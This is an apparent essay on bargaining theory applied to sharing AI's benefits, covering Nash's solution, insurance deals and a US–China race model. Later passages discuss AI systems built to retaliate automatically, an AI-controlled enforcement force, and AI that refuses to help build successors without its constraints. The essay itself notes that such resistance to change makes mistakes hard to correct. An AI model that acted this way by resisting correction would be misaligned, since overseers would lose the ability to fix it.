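# Bargaining in Advance over the Benefits of Advanced AI: Unknown Resources, Unknown Preferences and Missing Representatives

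## What a bargain needs before it can begin

Advanced AI here means systems that can do most of the work people now do for pay, including research. Such systems could produce very large gains. Unless people arrange otherwise, those gains would go first to the companies that own the systems and the states where those companies are based. Many people would like to agree on how to share the gains before they arrive, because a company or state that already holds most of them has little reason to negotiate. If nearly everyone stands to gain from settling the shares in advance, what stops them?

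A bargain needs certain things in place before it can begin, and for advanced AI each of them is partly missing. Even the benefits to be bargained over have little in common. They include income and access to the AI systems themselves. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, suggests that the US government could share narrow AI models useful mainly for defence with rival states, in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk work. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), adds the allocation of compute, meaning the processing capacity that AI runs on. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds ownership of sunlight and other stars, and political influence over such resources in case nobody may own them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.)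 A veto can't be divided neatly as money can, and a chip running one party's job isn't running the other's, whereas a model can serve both at once.

### The inputs and Nash's solution

Economists' standard way of setting out a bargaining problem goes back to the mathematician John Nash and has five inputs. The parties are the people, groups, firms, states or other beings whose agreement the bargain needs or whose interests it should serve. The feasible set is all the outcomes they could bring about by agreeing. Each party's utility function describes numerically how much it values each outcome, including risky ones. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The fifth input is some means of binding the parties to the result.

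Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which agreement two rational parties would reach, given all this. His answer is the one that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point:

(A's utility − A's disagreement utility) × (B's utility − B's disagreement utility)

Nash derived the product from four requirements. The parties must not settle for one agreement when another would be better for both (efficiency), and they must gain equally when the problem looks the same from either side (symmetry). The outcome must not depend on the zero or unit used to measure anyone's utility, since both are arbitrary. If the parties would pick an agreement from a larger set of options, they must still pick it when other options drop out (independence).

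Only the point with the largest product of gains over disagreement satisfies these conditions. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that point and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical region bounded by the line where the utilities sum to 2. In that region, efficiency and symmetry require the choice of (1, 1). Because (1, 1) also belongs to the original, smaller set, independence requires the same choice there.

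Suppose A and B can divide 100 units of something as they like, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is the amount A receives, and B's is the square root of the amount B receives. If A gets *x*, the product of their utilities is *x* × √(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is about 66.7. So A gets 66.7 units and B gets 33.3. If B's utility were also linear, each would get 50. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) works through the same case as a tariff negotiation, with the same two-to-one result.

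B does worse because it is risk averse. It prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, because each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. B values a coin toss between 100 units and nothing as much as 25 units for certain, so 25 units is the toss's certainty equivalent for B. For A, the certainty equivalent is 50.

At an even split, A would accept a risk of up to about 2% that the talks collapse to hold out for one more unit, while B would accept only about 1%, so B is more likely to give way. When A gets 66.7 units and B gets 33.3, each would accept a risk of about 1.5%. In general, when a deal divides sure amounts, a party's share under Nash's solution rises as its opponent becomes more risk averse. This can reverse when the agreement is itself a gamble that might leave someone worse off than no deal, because a cautious party then needs better terms before it will sign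 at all. Some deals over AI could well be of this kind.

The two-to-one split may correctly predict what hard bargainers do, but it is less appealing as advice to an arbitrator, since a poor party may be cautious precisely because the first few units matter so much to it. Kıbrıs distinguishes forecasting from advising and reviews several rival rules. One of them, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky characterised in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. It would give A about 62 of the same 100 units and B about 38. So even with complete inputs, the parties must accept a rule before the division is settled, though these two rules give fairly similar results.

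### Taking the inputs away

The gaps are larger when an input is missing. Suppose an arbitrator knows everything in the example except B's attitude to risk. B's share could then be 33.3, 50 or some other figure, and B has a reason to claim to be bolder than it is. Knowing that both parties prefer more to less doesn't help, because that is true whether B's utility is linear or square-root. Kıbrıs reports that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, for two parties, the only rules that depend only on how each party ranks the outcomes are those that let one party dictate and the one that always selects disagreement.

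Nash's model assumes that each party can compare any two prospects and fully knows the other's tastes. People with incomplete preferences fail the first condition because there are some pairs of options that they neither rank nor consider equally good. Someone could easily be in that position when comparing a guaranteed income today with a small share of another star system.

An unknown total need not prevent a bargain. *Sharing a Risky Cake* (Baqaee, 2011) extends Nash's bargaining solution to a random amount with known odds. The parties, A and B, agree on a schedule of what each gets at every possible total. In the best schedule, the value of one more unit to A, divided by its value to B, is the same at every total.

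If the total in the example is instead 50 or 150 with equal probability, applying this gives B 33.3 units in either case and leaves A with 16.7 or 116.7. In effect, A, who does not mind risk, insures B, who does. This is a contingent agreement, one whose terms depend on which of several listed events occurs. It works because the parties could list the possible totals in advance. The agreement has no terms for an unforeseen contingency, an event they could not have listed when they made it.

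The parties may also disagree about the odds. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, examined two parties who might build a single AI system to act for both. Critch proved that when their beliefs differ, a policy that gives each side's utility a fixed weight is generally worse for both than some other policy. To avoid this, the system has to judge what is good for each party by that party's own beliefs, and over time it has to give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the system observed. This arrangement resembles a bet that the parties agree to settle later. The result relies on common knowledge of what each party believes, which Critch calls a critical assumption.

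The disagreement point matters as much as the total. Suppose A could secure 40 of the 100 units without any agreement, and B still nothing. The surplus, which is what remains to divide after each party has received just enough to accept an agreement, is then 60 units. Nash's solution moves from 66.7 units for A and 33.3 for B to 80 and 20. If the alternative to agreement is instead a coin toss for all 100 units, A needs 50 units to accept an agreement and B needs 25 (their certainty equivalents), so the surplus is 25.

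Nobody knows which of these pictures best fits AI. Critch expects parties who cannot agree on a shared system to fall back on separate, competing ones, which could mean an arms race if the parties are states. In DiGiovanni's model, the options after failed talks range from leaving the resource alone to starting a conflict. The coin toss is a crude version of a race for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of nearly all future resources.

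The parties can also change the disagreement point while they bargain. Nash began with the simple case in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. That case poorly describes companies and states building advanced AI, whose decisions affect everyone, with or without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) adds threats to the problem, so that what each side would do if talks broke down becomes part of the bargaining.

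Each party's share depends on who counts as a party. Three parties with linear utilities get 33.3 units each, whereas two would get 50 each. If A faces a federation, A's share depends on whether the federation counts as one party or two. Kıbrıs describes a weighted form of Nash's solution for parties with unequal bargaining power, under which a linear A with three quarters of the power would take 75 units from a linear B. But somebody then has to supply the weights as well.

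Counting the parties requires deciding who has standing, that is, whose interests or views a decision must take into account. Most of those with a claim to standing could not attend the talks in person and would need a representative, a person or system that negotiates on a party's behalf. A credible representative is authorised by the party, knows what it wants, answers to it, and can bind it to the result. It is hard to name anyone who meets even the first of these conditions for humanity as a whole, or for people not yet born.

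Finally, a bargain needs a way to bind the parties. Nash assumed that agreements are enforceable. Without enforcement, whoever ends up holding the 100 units can ignore the agreed split of 66.7 and 33.3. States have no higher authority to appeal to. Private parties have courts, but Forethought points out that they cannot put a fortune that does not exist yet in escrow, and that most common-law courts will not enforce a transfer of income expected from a contract nobody has signed.

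### A complete bargain and a partial agreement

People often settle disputes without knowing each other's utility functions, so a missing input does not rule out agreement, but without it the model cannot determine which agreement they will reach, or should. A large surplus does not guarantee a deal either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which failed bargaining brought two governments to the brink of a nuclear war that both would have regarded as a catastrophe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments among the things that can lead to conflict or block mutual gains, for AI systems as for people. DiGiovanni does not assume that AI systems would reach a bargaining solution.

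The missing inputs give strong reason to think that nobody can now strike a complete bargain over AI's benefits, meaning one that fixes what every party gets in every outcome. Showing that no useful agreement is possible now would take a separate argument, because a partial agreement settles only some of the terms and can do without some of the inputs. The parties might fix a minimum for everyone and leave the rest open, or limit the deal to one kind of resource. Forethought discusses a deal restricted to resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. For private deals, it suggests a cap that would stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

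Some of this uncertainty may even help the parties reach a bargain. Before they can tell who will come out ahead, they choose rules from behind something like a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own future positions. They may then accept terms that the eventual winner would later refuse. Forethought mainly has in mind a deal between two great powers.

At least one historical agreement was made with very little information. *Carving up the future* recounts that Spain and Portugal finished negotiating a partition of the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps, and there was no consensus that he had found a new continent. The line lasted well enough that Brazilians speak Portuguese today. Spain and Portugal could not describe the feasible set, and they were able to agree partly because the people who lived on the land were not parties to the agreement.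 According to the essay, it is much too soon to divide the solar system in the same way, though somebody may try.

So an agreement can be possible and durable but still bad for those it leaves out. A modest agreement can also be unsafe. Forethought notes that when both sides know a deal will soon expire, they may race for the stronger position in the next round of talks, and the deal could break down before its term ends.

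## How shared uncertainty can make an early agreement easier

People who don't yet know how they will fare can sometimes agree on terms that they would fight over once they knew. The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical form in 1955. In his version, people choose a society's arrangements without knowing which position each of them will occupy. If they all maximise expected utility, meaning the average of their possible utilities weighted by probability, they will unanimously prefer the arrangement with the largest weighted sum of everyone's utility. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls described a similar situation, which he called the veil of ignorance, but he argued that people behind the veil would choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad, a rule known as maximin.

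Suppose one arrangement gives half the people a utility of 100 and the other half 10, while a second gives one half 45 and the other 40. Harsanyi's choosers, who have an equal chance of being in either half, would take the first because its average utility is higher, at 55 against 42.5. Rawls's choosers would take the second because its worst-off half gets 40 instead of 10. Adding up utilities seems to require comparing one person's with another's, and Forethought notes that people dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports utilitarianism without assuming such comparisons.

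The ideas the two theories share matter most for bargaining. Behind a complete veil, nobody knows whether they are strong or weak, so nobody can use their strength to get better terms. Once the veil lifts, the outcome depends much more on what each party could get without an agreement.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, applied the veil to superintelligence, meaning AI with far greater intellectual abilities than people have. Nobody is sure when or where such AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most actors are risk averse about wealth, so they would generally benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the winnings. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is plausibly true of power. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and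 a 90% chance of power over none.

In practice, the veil of ignorance is only partial, because some places are more likely than others to produce advanced AI. A country with no AI industry has almost no chance of winning, so it has little to offer the likely winners in a mutual insurance scheme. Its citizens would gain a great deal from joining, but any claim they have must rest on something else, such as fairness. The insurance argument is strongest among parties that each have a real chance of winning, such as the US and China.

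### Deals over shares, totals and moral questions

Forethought considers uncertainty about who will end up with the resources, how large the total will be, and which moral views are correct. Each creates an opportunity for a contingent agreement. Unlike the implicit bet that Critch described, these agreements don't require the parties to disagree about the odds.

When two cautious parties are uncertain about their relative shares, they can insure each other. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units while the other gets 25, and both have square-root utility. Each values this gamble as much as a guaranteed 56.25 units. If they agree to pool whatever they receive and divide it equally, each is guaranteed 62.5 units.

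When the parties don't know how large the total will be, a bolder party can insure a more cautious one. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob will each get 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie values units in proportion to their number. Bob has logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value for him. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large and that she will give him 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but he still prefers the deal because his certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount he would value as much as his uncertain share, rises from 31.6 units to 35.5.

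Uncertainty about morality can also make a deal attractive to both sides. Suppose Ava wants to do as much good as possible, while Ben has no strong moral view. There is a 10% chance that a totalist theory is correct (roughly, that a world is better the more wellbeing it contains in total). If it is, Ava thinks each unit would do 100 times as much good as it otherwise would. Ava and Ben will each hold 50 units whether or not the theory is correct. Ben promises Ava all of his units if it proves correct, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4, and Ava's expected impact nearly doubles, from 545 to about 1,040.

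Ava's impact can at most roughly double in this example, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. In a large market she could buy from many people, but her gain would still be limited to about tenfold, because she would be moving everything she owns into a case with a 10% chance of happening. Her gains from trade are therefore limited even when the moral stakes are enormous.

Ava and Ben also need to know who has won. Forethought suggests that they agree in advance on an AI model to act as arbiter, the wording of the question, and tests of the model's fairness and rigour. Moral questions are rarely settled firmly enough to compel agreement, so Ava and Ben would have to negotiate over the model and the wording. If they expected different models to favour different theories, that negotiation might be as hard to settle as the original question.

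### The two-power model

Forethought thinks that resource-sharing deals between major powers are the most promising of these, but also the hardest to bring about. Its calculation uses round numbers and assumes that, without a deal, either the US or China achieves a decisive strategic advantage. The winner then controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. If the US has probability *p* of winning, its expected utility without a deal is 4*p*, and China's is 4(1 − *p*).

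Each side's certainty equivalent is 10 raised to its expected utility:

US: 10^(4*p*) units

China: 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units

At even odds both exponents are 2, so each power values the race as much as 100 units for certain, even though it would get about 5,000 on average. Together they need 200 units to accept a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Any split that gives each of them more than 1% of the total is better for both than the race. At other odds the surplus is 10,000 minus the two certainty equivalents.

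| Chance that the US wins | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As the US pulls ahead, the surplus shrinks, because the amount the US needs climbs steeply while the amount China needs can fall only from 100 to about 1. An even split remains acceptable to both powers as long as the chance of an American victory is between about 8% and 92%, but it isn't necessarily the likely outcome.

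Nash's solution gives some idea of how the terms would change with the odds. At even odds, each power gets 5,000 units. People with this utility function would choose the same split behind a complete veil, whether they followed Harsanyi or Rawls. When the US has a 90% chance of winning everything, it gets about 8,850 units and China about 1,150. China would still much prefer this to a 10% chance of everything, but the terms now reflect American strength. Another reason to prefer deals made near even odds, according to Forethought, is that they leave power less concentrated, which allows more moral diversity and later trade between people with different values.

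### Why the leader would rather wait

Forethought argues that if the powers wait until they know more about who is ahead, the surplus can only shrink on average. Two powers that reason correctly from the same evidence should expect tomorrow's estimate of *p* to equal today's on average, because if they expected new evidence to favour the US, they would already have raised their estimate. The curve of the surplus against *p* bends downwards everywhere, so a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

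Suppose the US now has a 90% chance of winning, and in a year that chance will be either 99% or 81%, with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 units today. In a year it will be 879 if the chance has risen or 8,256 if it has fallen, an average of about 4,568.

The leader, the US, has more reason to wait than China does, even though China's luck could turn. Suppose each power always gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. A deal today gives the US about 6,989 units and China 3,011. A deal in a year gives the US either 9,560 or 5,866, an average of 7,713, and leaves China with an average of only 2,287.

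Forethought's reply is that China can offer the US a larger share for signing now, drawn from the surplus that delay would destroy. The conclusion holds in this example, but the description is a little misleading because every deal in the model divides the same 10,000 units. Whatever the US gains on average by waiting, China loses. Delay harms both powers by making them gamble on the terms. The US has logarithmic utility, so it values the prospect of 9,560 or 5,866 units as much as about 7,488 for certain. China values its own prospects at about 1,349. Together these come to less than 9,000 of the 10,000 units available, so both would prefer a deal today that gives the US 8,000 and China 2,000.

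### What the model takes for granted

The two powers in the model agree about the odds, but real governments can disagree. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon's 1995 article on why governments fight when a settlement would leave both better off, gives an example. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew more than almost anyone about what its own recently reformed army could do.

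Japanese leaders could not resolve the disagreement by sharing what they knew. The Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and revealing how Japan planned to win might have reduced its chances. Governments racing to build AI would have similar reasons to exaggerate their progress or hide it.

In Forethought's model, though, a deal is possible even with quite large disagreements about who would win. If each power thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would demand at least 3,981 units, leaving 2,038. If the powers are equally confident, no split is acceptable to both only when each puts its own chance above about 92%. If one put its chance at 95% and the other at 50%, more than a third of the total would remain after both minimum demands were met.

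This tolerance comes from how much both powers fear losing. If they valued twice as many units exactly twice as much, they would gain nothing from the deal, even if they agreed about the odds. Each power also needs to know how cautious the other is, but neither has much reason to reveal this.

The model also assumes that someone will win outright. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the US might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is not at all clear that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would be technically very demanding. If both powers expect to end the race with a reasonable share, an early deal is worth less to them as insurance. But the model also leaves out the dangers of the race itself, such as war or an accident with hastily built AI,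 and including them would make a deal more attractive.

A country also isn't really a single party. In the US, companies currently have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, but the government would make the promise. Patell and Guest think this difference matters less than it seems, because the government may buy the capabilities or become more closely tied to the companies. Foreign governments may also assume close ties that don't exist.

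Divisions within a country can still cause conflict with other countries. Powell's (2006) *War as a Commitment Problem* describes domestic factions that cannot commit to a division of benefits at home, so their states fight a war that unified states would have avoided. This problem is separate from deciding who may speak for a state.

### Why a winner's promise is hard to believe

The largest gap in the model is enforcement. If the powers agree on an even split and the US then wins, nothing in the model stops it from taking all 10,000 units. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same problem, in which both sides would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but the winner no longer has an incentive to share once superintelligence exists.

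This is a commitment problem. A party would benefit now from making a promise that others believed, but the others can see that it will later have reason to break it. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. People often cooperate because they will meet again and can punish cheating, but here the victim may be dead.

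The problem can cause a conflict well before anyone breaks a promise. Fearon considers a state that will soon become stronger and cannot commit to not demanding more when it does. Its rival may attack first, even if the two agree completely about the odds of winning a war. The rival may attack just because it expects very bad terms in a later peace, even if it does not fear a future attack.

Powell worked out how large the shift in power must be. Two states divide a stream of benefits, year after year, and either can start a war that destroys some of it and gives the rest to the winner. The rising state can offer its rival all of this year's benefits. From later years it can credibly offer only what it will be unable to win for itself by fighting, because it would take back anything more. If the whole offer is worth less to the rival than fighting now, bargaining fails. In Powell's general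 condition, this happens when:

increase in what the rising state could secure by fighting > total benefits − what both states could secure by fighting now

The right-hand side is the surplus from avoiding war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and both states care about the future nearly as much as the present. The rival will then attack if the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

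A race for a decisive strategic advantage could produce a much larger shift than that. If one side's chance of victory is about to rise from 50% to nearly 100%, then on Powell's condition the other side is deterred from attacking first only if war would destroy at least a third of the benefits. A nuclear war might well be that destructive, which is one reason to doubt that states would take the risk. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of one.

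A sharing deal could remove the weaker side's reason to attack, but only if that side believed the stronger side would keep it. The preferences in Forethought's model make this somewhat easier to believe, because taking all 10,000 units instead of 5,000 raises the winner's utility only from 3.7 to 4. If cheating carried even an 8% risk of ending up with 1 unit, a winner with these preferences would do better to keep its promise. Enforcement therefore doesn't need to be near certain. But some real risk has to remain after one side has pulled far ahead, and having a decisive strategic advantage largely means not facing such a risk.

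Concern for its reputation probably can't hold a government to such an agreement. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the US benefited from breaking it. Other states usually enforce promises by refusing to cooperate later with a government that breaks them, but that threat matters little to a country that no longer needs their cooperation.

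Gestures of goodwill do not solve the problem either, even when they require large sacrifices. An aggressive government would be at least as willing as a restrained one to make those sacrifices, since it gains more from not being attacked before it is ready. Even if a rival correctly judges the present government to be sincere, it may doubt that the next one will be, or that the same officials would remain restrained once they held overwhelming power.

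### Ways of making the promise hold

One response is to prevent either side from pulling far ahead. Forethought suggests that the powers could agree to grow in proportion to each other and to retaliate in small ways against small breaches. This works only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both sides care enough about future cooperation. Arms control agreements between the US and the Soviet Union worked roughly this way, with satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both countries would remain vulnerable to retaliation.

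Powell gives some theoretical support for moving in small steps. He describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that provides military strength, so each concession weakens the side that makes it. When power shifts smoothly with territory, the states never fight, and one gradually gives way. If power jumps suddenly at some point, such as a mountain pass, they may fight when they reach it. Balanced growth would be dangerous in the same way, and the gunslingers' problem would return, if AI progress contained such a jump or if one side could build up the decisive technology in secret.

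Better monitoring would reduce the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines whether mechanisms built into AI hardware could help major states assure one another that AI development won't significantly change the balance of power. Patell and Guest write that the necessary technology might take several more years to develop, and that an AI system without obviously threatening capabilities might still do research that leads to new weapons.

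Each side would also want to check compliance for itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for stopping the race to superintelligence rather than sharing the benefits of AI, supports separate verification by the US and China. Neither would then have to rely on the other's word, but both would still have to allow intrusive checks.

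Another response is for each power to bind itself. Forethought imagines AI systems that would retaliate in proportion to any breach, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. A government could also build the terms of the deal into AI systems able to damage the government's own assets if it cheated. In principle, this makes breaking the deal risky for a winner, which it otherwise would not be.

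It would also be technically difficult. As Patell and Guest point out, developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse particular requests. A rival would need to know that the systems it has seen work as described and that there are no powerful systems it hasn't seen. Ruling out unseen systems might require tracking most of the country's large computing facilities. For the commitment to last beyond one generation of AI, each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same constraint. A system that resists changes in this way is harder to correct if its designers have made a mistake.

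A simpler way to bind a country is to put something valuable where others can take it away. Patell and Guest suggest that the US could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the US broke its promise, that jurisdiction could seize or destroy the chips. The US could use them for as long as it kept its promise, so the arrangement need not have an end date. It is less clear whether this would deter a winner. A loss that looks enormous today may seem small to a country with powerful AI, which might also try to recover the chips by force. To prevent that, the jurisdiction could threaten to destroy the chips at the first sign of a breach, so that the US would have to attack both the jurisdiction and its own rival at once.

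The most ambitious proposal for enforcing an agreement comes from Forethought, which suggests that the US and China might jointly create an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. In the past, any force strong enough to police the great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks AI controllers could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would design them. But the plan depends on solving the still unsolved problem of steering AI reliably, and mistakes would be especially dangerous because neither country could overpower the enforcer if it went wrong.

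The powers could instead become more dependent on each other by merging some of their functions, as European states did with trade and currency. Forethought cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI together. This would remove much of the uncertainty about who will win, and so some of the need for insurance. But the leader would have to share its lead, and a power has the most reason to hold out for better terms when it is ahead.

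Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and notes that the powers could combine several methods. Timing is a serious difficulty because the surplus is largest while the odds are close to even, but several of the methods depend on AI more capable and trustworthy than any yet built. Signing early means relying on largely untested enforcement, but if the powers wait until the technology is proven, one side may already be too far ahead.

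Partial solutions could still help. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the US will get one, or that the US would use one to destroy other countries. A modest increase in confidence in a US promise could be enough to keep a rival with such doubts from attacking. The promise might also not need to last indefinitely if the rival expects to catch up or find another source of strength.

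## Resources that cannot yet be described or owned

The winner in Forethought's two-power model gets 10,000 units of resources, and the result is the same whatever a unit is. Negotiators would have to decide what they were dividing or find a way to avoid the question. Suppose two countries want to agree now on how to share sunlight that machines may one day collect in space. They could be ignorant in four ways, and a contingent agreement works much better for some kinds of ignorance than for others.

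| What the countries don't know | Example | Can they write terms for each case? |
|---|---|---|
| The amount, though they agree on the odds | The machines may collect 50 units or 150 | Yes |
| The odds | One country expects 150 units and the other expects 50 | Yes, and the terms will include a bet |
| The kinds of resource | The machines make possible something valuable that neither country has thought of | No, but they can agree on who will decide |
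| The rules of ownership | Nobody knows whether a country may own the sunlight it collects | Yes, if they can list the possible rules and enforce what they promise under each |

Agreed odds cause the least trouble, since the countries can insure each other in the ways already described.

### Owners who disagree about the odds

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a cake to illustrate the bet implicit in Critch's result on shared AI systems.

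Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 90% of 30, which is 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

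A robot that gave fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities could not carry out this bet. Whatever the cake's colour, it would give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above two thirds, give Bob the whole cake if her weight were below one third, and cut the cake in half if her weight were in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the options tie, but Critch and Russell show that no way of breaking the ties gives both owners 27.

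The robot therefore has to change the weights after it sees the cake. Critch and Russell's theorem concerns policies, meaning rules for what to do after anything the system might observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by their own beliefs. They prove that under such a policy each owner's weight must always be proportional to:

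owner's starting weight × probability the owner gave to what the system has observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5. Halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets all of it.

The proof relies on an imaginary coin toss. Before the system has observed anything, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two owners' expected utilities. We can treat the weights as the odds of a coin that decides which owner's picture of the world is true and whose utility counts. A system that treated this coin as real would use the ordinary rules of probability to update those odds as evidence came in, and the updated odds are the new weights.

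Small disagreements don't produce a bet here. An owner prefers 30 for being right to a certain 20 only if they are more than two thirds sure of their own colour. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the weights would move to 60 and 40, and the robot would still halve the cake.

Whether the bet makes Alice and Bob better off is debatable. They can't both be right about the odds, and someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from the bet, less than the 20 each would get from halving the cake. That may be their own business when only a cake is at stake, but if two governments bet their populations' shares of AI's benefits on conflicting forecasts, most of the people who bore the loss would never have believed the forecast that turned out to be wrong.

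### Whether the loser would keep to the bet

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gains nothing by cooperating. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Owners will probably keep some control over the system in most cases, but Critch and Russell leave that situation for later work.

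If Bob can switch the robot off or grab some of the cake, the bet must leave him enough that he would rather keep to it. Suppose a quarter of the cake is worth 10 to either owner and three quarters is worth 25. A bet that gives the winner three quarters and the loser a quarter is worth 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 to each owner beforehand. That is less than 27 but better than 20, and Bob would keep to the bet as long as he could get no more than a quarter by breaking it.

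An AI system that ran for years would settle many bets of this kind, and their effects multiply. Suppose that each year the first owner gives a 60% probability to what then happens and the second gives it 40%. After ten years, weights that started out equal would stand at about 58 to 1, even though the second owner's forecasts were never wildly wrong. If the two owners then come to agree about the future, the weights stay where they are, leaving the second owner with less than 2% of the weight and no disagreement through which to win any of it back. A government would be unlikely to accept this quietly. A minimum weight for each owner would make the arrangement easier to accept, but it would give up some of the expected gains from betting.

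The theorem also does not specify the starting weights. As Critch points out, a policy that served only one owner would count as Pareto-optimal, and the result does not account for what each owner could get by walking away. Owners have an incentive to exaggerate the value of that alternative, and perhaps to misreport their beliefs.

Alice shouldn't bet if she suspects that Bob has already looked at the cake, because his confidence is then evidence that should change her mind. Critch suggests that an owner might give up some weight in return for what the other knows. The same caution applies to a government whose rival is eager to bet that AI will progress slowly, because the rival may have seen results that the government hasn't.

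### When nobody can list the resources

Bets and insurance need a list of events. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin 2002) gives three reasons why a contract may not cover every case that the parties care about. A court may be unable to check what happened, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe some events, and writing all the terms may cost too much. An agreement about AI could easily have all three problems. Events that nobody can describe look like the hardest problem, because more effort in drafting won't remove it.

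Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides about the things a contract leaves out. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer, and then wants more because the book sells well. The contract has no terms for a second print run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, and they define owning an asset as holding all the rights over it that no contract has given away.

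Suppose a second run is worth 100 to the publisher and costs the printer 40, leaving a gain of 60 to share. If the printer owns the press and neither side can profit without the other, an equal division gives each of them 30. If the publisher owns the press and could hire someone else to run it for 50, it can make 50 without the printer. That leaves 10 to bargain over, and splitting it equally gives the publisher 55 in total and the printer 5. Ownership changes how the gain is divided, but the second run goes ahead either way, because Grossman and Hart assume that renegotiation is free once the facts are known.

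A gap in an AI agreement would similarly allocate whatever the agreement leaves out. Suppose a treaty divides income from AI services and the use of chips, and an AI system then finds a cheap way to make a valuable material that the treaty doesn't mention. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whoever owns the laboratory and the machines decides what to do with the discovery, and that will usually be a party that was already ahead.

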